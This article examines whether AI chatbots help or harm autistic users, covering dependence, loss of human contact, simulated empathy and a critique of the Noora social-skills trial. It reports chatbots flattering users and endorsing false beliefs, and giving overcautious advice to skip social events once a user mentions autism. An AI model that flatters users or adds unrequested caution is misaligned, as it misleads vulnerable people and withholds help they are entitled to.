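# Risks of AI chatbots for autistic users: dependence, loss of human contact and the limits of scripted social practice

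## Autism, chatbots and social practice: the background

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that affects, among other things, how a person communicates and interacts with others. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, autistic people have used chatbots (programs that converse in text or speech) to rehearse difficult conversations and to ask what other people mean. Some have used them for company. Clinicians, researchers and autistic people themselves disagree about whether chatbots help autistic users interact with other people or make them dependent on the program.

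### Autism, anxiety and loneliness

The World Health Organization (WHO) describes autistic people as having "some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication" in its fact sheet *Autism* (2025). Many also focus closely on details, find it hard to switch activities, or react unusually to sounds and other sensations. WHO estimates that about 1 person in 127 was autistic in 2021. The term "autistic person" covers people with a diagnosis and people who identify as autistic without one, and studies differ in which of these groups they include.

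Some autistic people live independently, while others need care all their lives. Harvard Health's *What is autism spectrum disorder?* notes that intellectual disability is a separate diagnosis, and WHO says that intellectual functioning among autistic people ranges from profound impairment to superior levels. Typed conversation with a chatbot requires reading and writing, so studies of people who already use them cover only part of the autistic population.

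Anxiety is common among autistic people, though the figures depend on what researchers count. *Longitudinal Analyses of Mental Health in Autistic Individuals* gives rates of current anxiety of 7.8% in autistic children, 21.5% in adolescents and 27% in adults. *Feasibility Study of a Novel App‐Based Anxiety Intervention for Autistic People* reports that as many as half may receive an anxiety diagnosis by adulthood. Difficulty in social communication can be a sign of either autism or anxiety, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

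In *Adverse outcomes for autistic people*, French, Newell and colleagues (2026) combined the findings of 134 earlier reviews and found that autistic people had more loneliness, fewer friends and lower-quality friendships, with bullying rates of 44% to 67%. In *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone*, Muris, Deckers and colleagues (2026) estimate that loneliness is roughly three to four times as common among autistic people as in neurotypical comparison groups (people who are not autistic and have no similar developmental difference). Yet autistic people also report a stronger wish for solitude. In one experiment they describe, 63 autistic children said they wanted less social contact than 69 other children did, but pulled pictures of faces towards themselves more strongly in a computer task. A fifteen-year-old told an assessor that she loved doing things on her own but felt lonely and low after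 three weeks without meeting anyone. An evening alone with a chatbot could therefore be welcome rest or a poor substitute for company, and an observer could not tell which by watching that evening alone.

### Masking and the double empathy problem

Many autistic people hide their autistic traits and behave as others expect to fit in. Researchers call this masking or camouflaging. People who mask may copy a colleague's manner, force eye contact or prepare a social script, which is a set form of words or sequence of steps for a social situation. They do it to keep a job, make friends or avoid bullying, and many describe it as exhausting.

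Hodge and Meltzoff (2026) reviewed 48 studies in *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* and found that people who mask more generally report worse mental health. Of 24 papers that examined depression, 19 found a positive link. The link was strongest for what the questionnaires label assimilation, which includes forcing oneself through social contact and feeling unable to be authentic. It was weaker for compensation, which covers mimicry and skills prepared in advance, and some studies found no link between compensation and depression. Rehearsal with a chatbot looks more like compensation, so their warning against interventions that encourage masking applies less strongly to it.

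It is also unclear whether masking leads to poor mental health or the other way round. Van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflaging in autism*, followed 332 autistic adults for about two years and found no evidence that masking came before a decline in mental health. Those who masked most at the start improved slightly. However, the participants were 52 years old on average and many had presumably masked for decades, so the study would have missed any harm that began early in life. They also completed the second round of questionnaires during the Covid-19 pandemic.

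Masking puts the work of adjustment on the autistic person. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is himself autistic, questioned the assumption behind this in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012). He described a "double empathy problem", "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", meaning that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to read the other. Milton also rejected the idea of a fixed set of social rules for people to follow, because people create much of a conversation's meaning as they talk. If he is right, learning a stock of correct replies can only partly prepare someone for conversation, and training one party addresses only half of the problem.

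The experimental evidence is mixed. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, had 311 people pass stories along chains of autistic, non-autistic or mixed membership. An earlier, smaller study had found that mixed chains lost more of the story, but this one found no such difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Rapport was better, though, when people knew each other's diagnosis. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, had 143 adults build towers in groups of four, and the all-autistic groups found it friendlier and more enjoyable than the mixed groups did. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, consider the double empathy idea poorly defined and too easily confused with related ones. *In defense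 of the double empathy problem hypothesis* disputes this. Milton's description of two-way misunderstanding holds up reasonably well. The stronger claim, that autistic people communicate efficiently with each other and lose information only when communicating with non-autistic people, has less support than it did before 2025.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Present-day chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to produce likely continuations. The model processes text in short pieces called tokens. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the whole conversation so far. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings. Developers first adjust these so that the model predicts a vast body of existing writing, then adjust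 them again so that it is more likely to give the kinds of reply they want, which are helpful, polite and often warm. Many recent models also generate pages of intermediate working in the same way before they answer.

A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a colleague wants the reply to be right about that colleague, but the model has only the words the user typed. It has no information about the colleague's facial expression or last month's quarrel unless the user mentions them. It can produce a fluent, sympathetic reply even when the user's account is incomplete.

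A chatbot's warmth is a weak guide to the accuracy of its answers, because developers can increase warmth separately. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on real chatbot replies that had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The warmer models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. They were also about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief, a tendency known as sycophancy. Models trained on a cold, concise style showed no comparable loss. The five models date from 2024, the questions were factual, and nobody tested autistic users in particular, so the figures will not transfer directly to social advice from a current chatbot.

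### Coaching chatbots, companions and general assistants

Three kinds of product use this technology. Coaching chatbots provide only exercises in a specific skill, with feedback. Examples are Noora, a Stanford University program for practising empathetic replies, and Skill Coach, from the Israeli start-up Arrows. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Paradot, are presented as a friend, partner or character for open-ended conversation. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, are all-purpose programs that people also use for advice and company.

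Suppose an office worker corrected a colleague's figures in a meeting. The colleague has been curt since, and she wants to speak to him tomorrow.

A coaching chatbot would set her an exercise, such as typing a response to a line from an imaginary colleague who is upset about a meeting. It would then mark her response, perhaps noting that she offered a solution before acknowledging how he felt, and move on to the next line. It would offer little insight into this particular man.

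The companion, in character, would probably say that it was sorry she had had such a horrible day and that she had only been trying to help, then ask how she was feeling. She could get it to play the colleague, but nothing in the product steers her towards tomorrow's conversation, and the character is available at any hour.

A general assistant would most likely list reasons why the colleague might be curt, suggest an opening sentence and offer to draft a message or act out the scene, whichever she chose. If she wrote to it seeking comfort, it could just as easily spend the evening consoling her.

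People do not always use chatbots as intended, so researchers need to ask what a person does with a product as well as what type of product it is. Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* describes Elías López, a data analyst diagnosed with autism at 30, who uses the companion app Paradot to practice talking to colleagues. He values the practice but complains that the characters "say 'yes' to everything".

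### Why autistic people turn to them

Autistic users often mention availability. A chatbot answers at any hour and can be asked the same question repeatedly without showing impatience. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed posts by self-identified autistic users of ChatGPT and also found relief at not having to mask or fear giving offence. The exchange does lack visible judgement, whatever the model's output may imply about the user.

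Communicating by text also helps. Muris and colleagues list prediction, reciprocity and rapid processing among the demands that make social contact tiring for autistic people. In a typed conversation, the user has no facial expressions to decode or eye contact to manage, and can take ten minutes to reply. López prefers messaging to telephone calls because he cannot tolerate the noise. Autistic users may also like the style of a chatbot's answers. In a study of workplace advice summarised in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic participants preferred a chatbot to a human adviser because its answers were structured, earnest in tone and convenient to get.

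Human support is often unavailable. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, describe long waiting lists and specialists concentrated in cities and richer countries, with families in rural and poorer places the worst served. Their account deals largely with children, but French and colleagues note that adults also lack evidence-based support after diagnosis. For many users, the risks of a chatbot should therefore be weighed against having no help. However, the features that make a chatbot easy to use also remove much of the difficulty of talking to people, including the difficulty that practice is supposed to prepare users for.

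### Over-reliance, dependence and displacement

Three different harms tend to run together in discussion of these products.

- **Over-reliance** is trusting or using a chatbot's help where it is wrong, or where the person would do better without it.
- **Dependence** is distress or difficulty in functioning without the chatbot, or use that continues despite harm.
- **Displacement** is the movement of time or trust from people to the chatbot, so that human contact falls.

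The office worker can illustrate over-reliance, dependence and displacement. She over-relies on a general assistant if she asks it why her colleague is curt, accepts its answer that he feels humiliated, and sends him a long apology, when in fact he had a migraine. A single question is enough for this to happen. She is dependent if the advice is always sound but she cannot face the office without it one morning when the service is down. If she copes well without the service but has stopped ringing her sister after bad days because she tells the chatbot instead, it has displaced that contact, even if she feels fine.

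Real cases can mix dependence on a chatbot with displacement of human contact. One user in the study by Ma and colleagues reported being unable to send an email without running it through ChatGPT. This meets the definition of dependence, but the user was still emailing people, so contact had not obviously fallen. *Supporting Individuals in Using AI Chatbots*, a guide from the Pennsylvania autism service ASERT, tells caregivers to watch for anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable, which is a sign of dependence. It also lists ignoring friends and family and confiding only in the chatbot, which are signs of displacement, though ASERT groups them under addiction.

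Heavy use alone does not mean that someone trusts a chatbot too much, depends on it or has lost human contact. Someone who spends three hours a day using an assistant to plan tasks and reword messages may still check its advice, manage without it during an outage and see the same friends as before. Those hours may have replaced television or welcome solitude. The reviews of gaming and internet use covered by French and colleagues similarly define problematic use as excessive use that affects daily life. Infrequent use can also cause harm, since a person who consults a chatbot once a month can still act on one disastrous answer. Harm is harder to identify in someone who has no human contact to lose. The chatbot may relieve the discomfort that would have led that person to seek company, and a count of hours or friends would miss this.

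Any judgement about chatbots for autistic users therefore depends on several factual questions. Do replies practised with a chatbot carry over to other people, other places and unrehearsed situations, which psychologists call generalisation? Is the chatbot's advice accurate, and does it get worse when users say they are autistic? Where heavy users are lonelier or more distressed, did the chatbot cause this, or did they turn to it because they were lonely? What would they otherwise have done with the time, and with whom? Much of the evidence on dependence comes from the general population, so how far does it apply to autistic people, who often have different reasons for using a chatbot and different alternatives to it?

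## Why harm is expected, and why some disagree

Researchers were warning about autistic people's use of chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release, when they had almost no studies of it to draw on. They reasoned from what they knew about anxiety, friendship and how chatbots respond. The four arguments that recur give reasons to expect harm, but they cannot show that it has happened, how often, or to whom. Each rests on factual claims that research could test, and most replies dispute one of those claims.

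### Relief that rewards avoidance

Psychologists explain persistent anxiety partly by avoidance. Someone who dreads a phone call feels better as soon as they decide not to make it, and that relief makes them more likely to put off the next call. They also never find out that the call would have gone well enough. Applied to chatbots, the argument has four premises:

1. Many autistic people find contact with others stressful, and a chatbot offers conversation and comfort without that stress.
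2. The relief rewards them for choosing the chatbot, so they choose it more often.
3. The chatbot takes up time that they would otherwise have spent with people.
4. Social confidence and skill fade without practice.

Those who expect harm conclude that chatbot use makes autistic users more anxious about people and less able to deal with them, which makes the chatbot even more appealing.

In *Social chatbot use (e.g., ChatGPT) among individuals with social deficits*, a two-page letter to the *Journal of Behavioral Addictions*, Franze, Galanis and King (2023) repeat an earlier proposal that relief from social anxiety could turn into a dependency that damages real relationships. They treat it as a proposal and ask for controlled studies that follow people over time. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) discuss a related idea, the disembodied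 disconnect hypothesis, which holds that digital contact can worsen anxiety and erode social skills in lonely or anxious people because it reduces the little in-person contact they have. If so, the people most attracted to companion chatbots may also be most at risk of harm from them. Smith and colleagues write about users in general, not autistic users.

The premise that chatbots take time away from people is the one that most needs data. Defenders reply that chatbots often replace solitude rather than friends. Participants in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* usually said they turned to chatbots "When I'm alone", which included late nights, insomnia and the time before a date. Few people have a friend they can call at three in the morning. But a person who is alone may still have someone to contact. *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* reports that eight of its neurodivergent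 participants used AI in place of people, in some cases to avoid burdening their friends. Those participants had friends they could have turned to, and the friends might not have minded.

Researchers could test the argument by following autistic people who start using a chatbot and similar people who do not, and counting how often each group sees or talks to others. If contact held steady or rose among the users, including the most anxious of them, the argument would fail. Results from other populations are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people in which daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with word games. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults that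 suggests chatbot use may deepen loneliness over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies that found more loneliness, some that found less and some that found no measurable effect.

Even a count of contacts would not show whether less contact was bad for the person. In the essay *Two Reasons Why I Use Chatbots*, Bermann, who is autistic, describes leaving a situation because of sensory overload and then feeling that this had been an overreaction. The chatbot described leaving as a sensible response to the surroundings, since Bermann had not been obliged to stay. That is probably good advice for someone who is overloaded, but it would give someone who is only nervous the reward for avoidance that critics describe. The chatbot has only the user's own account from which to tell the two apart. The risk grows if chatbots are more cautious with autistic users, and *Disclosing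 autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they recommend skipping social events more often once a user mentions the diagnosis.

### A partner who never objects

Franze and colleagues add their own concern about manners. They observe that some chatbots have "a generally servile quality", accepting almost any input and requiring little courtesy in return. A user may therefore get used to steering every conversation towards a favourite subject, skipping through the other party's replies, or going over the same topic repeatedly. The user can also pause, delay or end the exchange without social consequences.

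The argument depends on three premises: chatbots tolerate behaviour that people would not, users form habits around what the chatbot tolerates, and they carry those habits into conversations with people, who take offence or lose interest. If all three hold, talking to a chatbot can leave someone worse at talking to people than no practice at all.

Few would dispute that chatbots are tolerant. Elías López, the Paradot user, makes the same complaint, and Valentina Pitardi, a marketing researcher who studies companion apps, told Scientific American that users can end up with "an algorithm dressed up as a human telling you that you're right". The claim that habits carry over to human conversation is the weak point of the argument. People type curt fragments into search engines all day without speaking to their colleagues that way. Critics who doubt that good habits learned from a chatbot will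 transfer also need to explain why bad ones would. Perhaps hours of open-ended talk every night form stronger habits than a few exercises a week, but that is a guess. Smith and colleagues list both the decay of social skills and the spread of bad habits to human relationships as effects that researchers had not yet documented.

The public version of the warning was firmer than the original, although the evidence had not changed. In the letter, Franze and colleagues wrote that "certain chatbot interactions may be counterproductive" to social skills. Two months later, a press release from the University of South Australia (2023) quoted Franze, then an honours psychology student, as saying, "All of this is counterproductive to developing appropriate social skills". The letter reports no experiment, so its more cautious wording is more reliable.

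A fair test would record autistic people in unscripted conversation with strangers before and after several months of chatbot use, with a comparison group and raters who did not know who had used a chatbot. If the users interrupted no more than before and their partners enjoyed the conversation just as much, the argument would be wrong, at least for that kind of use. López's experience is some evidence against the argument. He told Scientific American that talking to his Paradot characters helped him find a way to tell people he is autistic, and that they reacted far better than he had feared. But this is one satisfied user's account, so it shows little more than that harm is not inevitable.

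Some autistic users also see a benefit in what Franze and colleagues count as a fault. A partner that can wait, repeat itself and stay on one subject may be an accommodation, as subtitles are for someone with poor hearing. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes an autistic businesswoman whose Replika companion suited her preference for writing, tolerated her style of communication and supported her in dropping the scripts she kept up at work. But the company could withdraw this accommodation without asking her, and a software update later changed the companion beyond recognition.

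The accommodation reply succeeds if the person wants support from the chatbot, because a pause button is useful for that. If she wants to rehearse, though, the button keeps her from practising how to reply under time pressure. The office worker who hopes to resolve the tension with her colleague cannot pause him while she thinks, and he may change the subject or walk off. To prepare her for that conversation, a rehearsal partner would sometimes have to be impatient.

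Another objection, based on the double empathy problem, is that the argument takes non-autistic standards for granted. Franze and colleagues write of "social deficits" and "poor social habits", but some listeners may enjoy the long talk about a single subject that others find tiring. If Milton is right, training only the autistic person addresses only half the problem. Ma and colleagues therefore propose that designers build chatbots that translate in both directions, so that the autistic user does not have to do all the adapting. Bermann already uses a chatbot to turn emails from "neurotypical" into something easier to understand, and a manager could use one to make sense of a blunt message from an autistic employee.

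This objection changes what should count as a bad habit, but chatbots may still teach some. An autistic person may also have good reasons to learn what a particular interviewer expects, even if the expectation is unfair. Trials to settle the question should therefore ask both people in a conversation how it went, rather than score only the autistic person against a neurotypical norm.

### Company without reciprocity

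Researchers usually define loneliness as a gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. The third argument starts from the premise that people want to matter to someone, which includes being chosen, being needed and sometimes having to give way. A chatbot needs nothing and accepts anyone who opens the app. It can ease the feeling of loneliness for an evening, but it leaves much of that want unmet, so a person who relies on it will stay lonely.

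Smith and colleagues make the most detailed case for expecting harm, drawing on fifty years of research into human relationships. People benefit from giving support as well as receiving it, and from negotiating and making sacrifices for a partner, but chatbots make only superficial requests of their users. Automatic acceptance may also mean less to users. In one experiment they describe, participants spent 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online or a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, yet participants found the human partners more likeable and responsive. Users also encounter little that is new, because developers often design companions to match the user's own style. Data & Society's researchers similarly warn that the exchange can become "an echo of one's own scripts".

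*Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?*, by Hollis in *AI & Society*, is a critical analysis rather than a trial. Hollis starts from the view that autistic adults are often lonely because their social environments do not accommodate them, not because they lack interest in others. After comparing companion chatbots with the methods researchers commonly propose for reducing loneliness, Hollis concludes that chatbots may serve as temporary support. But Hollis argues that developers must design them around autistic ways of relating if they are to relieve loneliness effectively and avoid deepening isolation or dependence. If Hollis is right about the cause, even an excellent companion would not fix an office that is too loud or stop colleagues from misreading what an autistic person says.

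Hollis also warns against designs that rest on conventional assumptions about communication, loneliness and relationships, which applies to the reciprocity argument too. Negotiation and sacrifice are good for many people, but the give and take can be tiring for autistic people. Some may want a friend who asks a great deal of them, while others may want an hour of undemanding talk about railways. The argument assumes that autistic users want reciprocity in particular and stay lonely without it, and that assumption needs data.

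Short experiments cannot settle this. Smith and colleagues report that 15 minutes with a companion built on the older model GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as an online chat with a person did, but brief relief is consistent with the argument. Evidence against it would have to come from autistic people who had relied on a chatbot for a year or more, had few human ties, and reported neither much loneliness nor a wish for more company. A survey of 101 Replika users comes closest. They felt closer to their Replika than to a colleague, an acquaintance or even a close friend, but less close to it than to a close family member. However, the survey was not about autism, and its respondents were likely to be people who enjoy Replika.

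Users' contentment is also hard to interpret. The review *Human 2.0?* raises the possibility that users come to see AI companions as more attentive than real people, and so lose some of their motivation to seek human company. Such users might truthfully report no unmet need because they no longer expect anything from people. Researchers would learn more by asking what users would choose if patient, accommodating human company were available. They would also need to know what users had before the chatbot. The autistic writer Maxfield Sparrow, in *I Embrace My Robot Overlords (and ChatGPT)* (2023), an essay for the website Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, calls ChatGPT a comforting illusion "in a life with few humans available for connection". The program falls short of a good friend, but Sparrow was comparing it with an evening spent ill and alone.

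### Simulated empathy and misplaced trust

A chatbot can write the sentences a caring person would write, and people tend to read such sentences as signs of care, regardless of their source. The fourth argument is that users therefore come to believe the system understands them and is concerned for them, so they trust its advice and confide in it more than they should.

Iliana Depounti and Simone Natale call social AI "artificial sociality", meaning that it simulates social behaviour and emotional connection without possessing them, according to Loughborough University's *The 'illusion' of social AI*. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who over-rely on companion chatbots, traces the impression of a two-way relationship to replies that fit what the user has just written, continuity between conversations, and the appearance of an inner life. Some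 companies encourage this impression. According to Scientific American, Paradot's website claimed its characters "live just like human beings" and have their own emotions and consciousness. The head of the company behind Moxie, a robot for teaching social skills to autistic children, told the magazine that children very easily take it for a real being.

Many adults know that a chatbot cannot care about them. Smith and colleagues use the term "dual consciousness" for users who know this and feel cared for all the same. Sparrow fits the description, having felt "heard and seen" by what the essay calls software with no soul or emotions inside it. But someone who knows that a chatbot has no feelings can still be wrong about how candid it is. Sparrow took comfort in ChatGPT's view of some social troubles, confident that it was not just saying what the user wanted to hear, "because it's not programmed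 to do that". Ibrahim and colleagues later found that warmer models were more sycophantic. This gives good reason to doubt Sparrow's explanation, because it means that a model can flatter without anyone having programmed it to.

So it is more important to test whether simulated empathy makes people trust bad advice than whether they believe the machine is conscious. Researchers could give people the same mix of sound and bad advice in a warm style and in a plain one. If participants rejected the bad advice equally often in both styles, simulated empathy would not be misleading them in the way that matters most. To show anything about autism, the experiment would need enough autistic and non-autistic participants to compare the two groups.

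Without such a comparison, the claim that autistic people are especially easy to fool may itself be a stereotype. Sparrow hesitated to publish the essay for this reason, noting that autistic people who love computers and autistic people who are like computers are both tropes. Smith and colleagues cite psychology research on people in general, who are polite to machines and readily infer mental states in robots. They suggest that lonely people are less likely to correct that first impression on reflection. Loneliness is more common among autistic people, so more of them may be at risk, but the risk would come from loneliness rather than from any gullibility inherent to autism.

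Autistic users might even be quicker to notice the failures. *Empathic AI for Autism* points out that developers train empathic chatbots on neurotypical norms of emotional expression, which often differ from autistic ones. If a chatbot keeps misreading someone's mood, the errors regularly remind them that it does not understand. López says that when he becomes too absorbed in his characters' advances, their predictable replies bring him out of it. But someone who already doubts their own judgement of social situations could believe a misreading if it is fluently worded. Both effects are plausible, and only data on how much autistic users trust chatbots can show which occurs.

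### Autistic opponents and defenders

Autistic people have argued on both sides. On 22 November 2026, the board of Autistics for Autistics (A4A), a Canadian self-advocacy organisation, published *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy*, which it describes as the first statement of its kind from an autistic-led organisation. The board mainly objects to therapy for children as young as three in which, it writes, the therapist watches monitors in another room while an AI toy plays with the child or teaches her to smile. It argues that such programs destroy the human connection autistic children need most, and that their only purpose is to save therapy centres money. It also opposes all AI friendships and relationships because, it writes, "People need people".

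The board cites no studies and regards the central point as obvious. Part of its case is moral, and no trial could refute it. Someone who believes that a small child is owed a human playmate will not change their mind because the child's scores went up. The claim that these programs destroy connection is factual, however, and it is most plausible in the setting the board describes, where someone other than the child decided that a person who used to be in the room should leave. An adult who opens a general assistant at midnight has chosen to do so, and may not be replacing any human company. A4A Ontario acknowledges that technology appeals to autistic adults worn out by work and noise, and accepts that online spaces can help them find others like themselves, but it does not consider whether a chatbot could help someone reach those spaces.

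Sparrow anticipated some of this criticism nearly four years earlier. The essay says Sparrow had already followed the advice to "put yourself out there" and had made real friends online. It recommends ChatGPT as an "adjunct companion" and warns readers against using it as a therapist or best friend, and against losing touch with people. Sparrow was fairly relaxed about overuse, partly because the service at the time cut users off after too many messages in an hour, a limit the company was free to lift.

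Bermann gives "I can be myself" as the main reason for using a chatbot, and sees it as a criticism of how other people treat autistic people. Bermann concedes that chatbots affirm choices they shouldn't and that their makers may want to keep users talking, but directs the remedies at people who shame others for being different and at therapy services that deter people by making them book by telephone, rather than at the chatbots. Noah Weinberger, a neurodivergent policy researcher, is more concerned with who makes decisions about AI. In *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice* (2025), Weinberger applies the disability-rights principle "Nothing about us without us" to AI policy, and argues that the people who rely most on these systems should help determine how they work.

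Sparrow and the A4A board both want autistic people to have human company, but they disagree about what chatbots do to people who have too little of it. The board says chatbots draw people away from one another, while Sparrow and Bermann say they turned to chatbots after other people had failed them or were not there. Each account could be true for some people. If so, a general verdict for or against chatbots would be wrong for many.

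## Trials of chatbot practice: do rehearsed replies carry over to people?

Trials could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers can ask autistic people to practise with a chatbot for a few weeks, then have them talk to a person and measure what they do differently. Very few researchers have done this. In the main randomised trial, which had 30 participants, people who practised with Stanford's coaching chatbot Noora replied more supportively to a person afterwards. How much this helps them in daily life depends on whether they also use the skill in other conversations.

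### Why practised skills stay in the training setting

A social script ties a reply to a cue. A teacher says "I had an awful day", and the learner answers "I'm sorry, what happened?" At work the cue is rarely this clear. A colleague sighs, or mentions that the printer has broken again, while two other people are talking. To use the script, the learner has to recognise this as the kind of complaint they practised answering, judge whether the colleague wants sympathy or help with the printer, and find a gap in which to speak. Learners don't practise these skills by repeating the reply, so they can know it perfectly and still rarely use it.

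Programmes led by people also have difficulty producing skills that carry over. According to *Combined social communication therapy at home and in education*, which reports a trial with young autistic children in England, early interventions reliably improve communication measured close to the treatment, but there is much less evidence of improvement elsewhere, such as at school. The same report describes inconsistent findings on whether single behaviours transfer, although many people assume that autistic people find generalisation especially hard. These findings don't justify assuming in advance that practice with a chatbot will fail to carry over.

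Two small studies of job training suggest that where people learn social skills affects how well those skills carry over. In *Using Video Modeling Plus Feedback to Teach Vocational Social Skills* (2024), three autistic young people learned workplace social skills from videos and feedback in a simulated workplace. They did very well in the simulation, but results were mixed when they dealt with new supervisors or moved to a workplace in the community. The interns in *Behavioral Skills Training on Conversational Skills of Students with Autism* (2023) had training at their internships as well as in mock conversations, and all of them used conversational skills more accurately with coworkers on the job.

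Researchers often do not test whether learned skills carry over to other situations. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Management Interventions in Teaching Daily Living Skills* found that only 5 of its 15 studies had tested for such generalisation. Those five had good results, but they were too few to support a conclusion, and they concerned daily tasks rather than conversation.

PEERS, the best-studied social-skills course for autistic young adults, is designed to help participants use what they practise outside the classroom. They rehearse with feedback, do homework between sessions, and have caregivers who learn how to help them apply the lessons. The review *Psychosocial therapeutic approaches for high-functioning autistic adults* describes three randomised trials in which PEERS improved social skills and engagement and reduced loneliness, with some effects still present after four months. However,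 *Fostering Friendship and Dating Skills Among Adults on the Autism Spectrum*, a trial of the Polish version, relied on reports from participants and their parents, who knew about the training, and no independent observer watched the participants socialise. The Noora trial was stronger on this point because it recorded conversations and had people score them.

### How the Noora trial worked

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, 2025) tested Noora with people aged 11 to 35. To take part, they had to have been diagnosed with autism in childhood, be able to hold a 20-minute conversation, and respond with empathy to no more than 60% of the openings in a test conversation. The researchers excluded people who identified as autistic without a diagnosis, and 26 of the 30 participants were male, so the trial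 leaves out many of the adults who use general assistants for social advice.

Each exercise began with a short statement, such as "My current job is too stressful", which Noora displayed and read aloud. The user first rated the statement as positive, neutral or negative and was told whether the rating was right. The user then typed or spoke a reply, and GPT-4, the language model behind Noora, graded it and explained the grade. If the reply passed, confetti appeared on the screen. If it failed, as "Well mine isn't" did, Noora displayed a better reply, which in this example expressed sympathy and asked whether the speaker was looking for a new job.

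Only GPT-4's grades and comments were unscripted. The research team had checked all of the roughly 330 statements beforehand and written the model answers themselves. Users could not choose a topic or carry on a conversation. Koegel and colleagues restricted the program partly to prevent invented or inappropriate content, and partly because they worried that autistic users might treat an open-ended chatbot as a friend and become more isolated.

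Fifteen people used Noora straight away, and 15 went on a waiting list. The users were asked to do ten exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Most did more than the expected 200, though one did only 55.

Before and after those four weeks, each participant had a video call of about 20 minutes with a specialist in special education. During ordinary conversation, the specialist mentioned at least three pieces of bad news, such as waking up with a headache, and two of good news. A reply counted as correct if it was relevant and showed understanding or offered support. This standard was easy to meet. "Oh no!" and "Bummer" were correct responses to a bad day, while "Uh huh" and "Everyone has bad days" were not.

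| Group | Appropriate replies before | Appropriate replies after | Reported average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noora users | 16.67% | 50.94% | 37.67 points |
| Waiting list | 28.87% | 31.40% | 2.53 points |

In a call with the minimum of five remarks from the specialist, the average Noora user would have gone from responding well to fewer than one to responding well to two or three. The difference in gains between the groups was statistically significant. In 28 of the 30 final calls, the specialist did not know which group the participant was in. An independent rater who rescored a third of the recordings agreed with the original scores 88% of the time.

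Individual results varied widely. At least two users went from 20% to 100%, while about a third of the group improved only slightly. Koegel and colleagues gave a few of those who had gained little or nothing another four weeks with Noora. All of them improved during that time, but there was no comparison group.

### How much weight the result can bear

The groups were not as random as the design implies. Because of a technical fault, Noora showed the first ten people assigned to it some statements that did not call for empathy. The researchers removed all ten from the study and recruited ten replacements, whom they matched with people already in the control group. This was a reasonable response, but two-thirds of the final Noora group therefore seem to have joined as replacements rather than through the original random assignment. Later participants may have differed from earlier ones in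 ways that nobody recorded.

The Noora group also started 12 points lower. Participants qualified by scoring badly on a short test, and people chosen for a bad score tend to do somewhat better next time whatever happens in between, because some of them were having an off day. A group that starts lower has more room to improve in this way. This effect cannot explain most of the gain, since the researchers chose the waiting-list group in the same way and its scores barely changed. But it is a reason to compare the final scores as well as the gains. The final scores differ by about 20 points, or one planted remark in five. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten in groups of this size.

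The figures are also inconsistent. When the same 15 people take a test twice, their average gain has to equal the difference between their two averages. For the Noora group that difference is 34.27 points, but Koegel and colleagues report an average gain of 37.67. The error is small and would not change the conclusion, but one of the three published numbers must be wrong or come from a different set of people.

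Comparing Noora users with people on a waiting list creates a subtler problem. After a few hundred exercises, the users knew which kind of remark the researchers cared about. When a friendly stranger on a video call mentioned a headache, they had good reason to recognise a test, while the people on the waiting list had been given no such hint. A comparison group that had read a page of advice on sympathetic replies would have shown how much of the gain came from practice and how much from knowing what the researchers wanted.

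The remarks in the call closely resembled the ones on the screen. None was identical, but both sets were short first-person announcements of good or bad news, and the call contained five in 20 minutes, which is probably more than most conversations contain. The trial shows that the practice carried over to a live person whom the user had to answer in real time, a real achievement for a program with no live conversation. It does not show that the practice carries over to a colleague who sighs at the printer, or to someone who is upset with the user.

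The researchers also stopped measuring after the final call, at about four weeks, so nobody knows whether the Noora users still replied in the new way months later. In *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* (2026), a review of robots and generative AI for autistic children, Grewal, Roy and colleagues recommend at least six months of follow-up because children often lose interest in a new device after some weeks or months.

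Koegel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine effects on jobs or relationships. They also did not measure loneliness, time spent with people or distress without the program, so the trial cannot show whether Noora displaces human contact or leads to dependence. Eleven of the 15 users said they could use the skills regularly, 14 said they would recommend Noora, and many asked to keep using it, but answers about confidence in conversation were more mixed.

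Lynn Kern Koegel, who led the study, edits the journal that published it and is a partner in a private autism consultancy. The paper discloses both facts and states that she took no part in the editorial process.

### What the users learned

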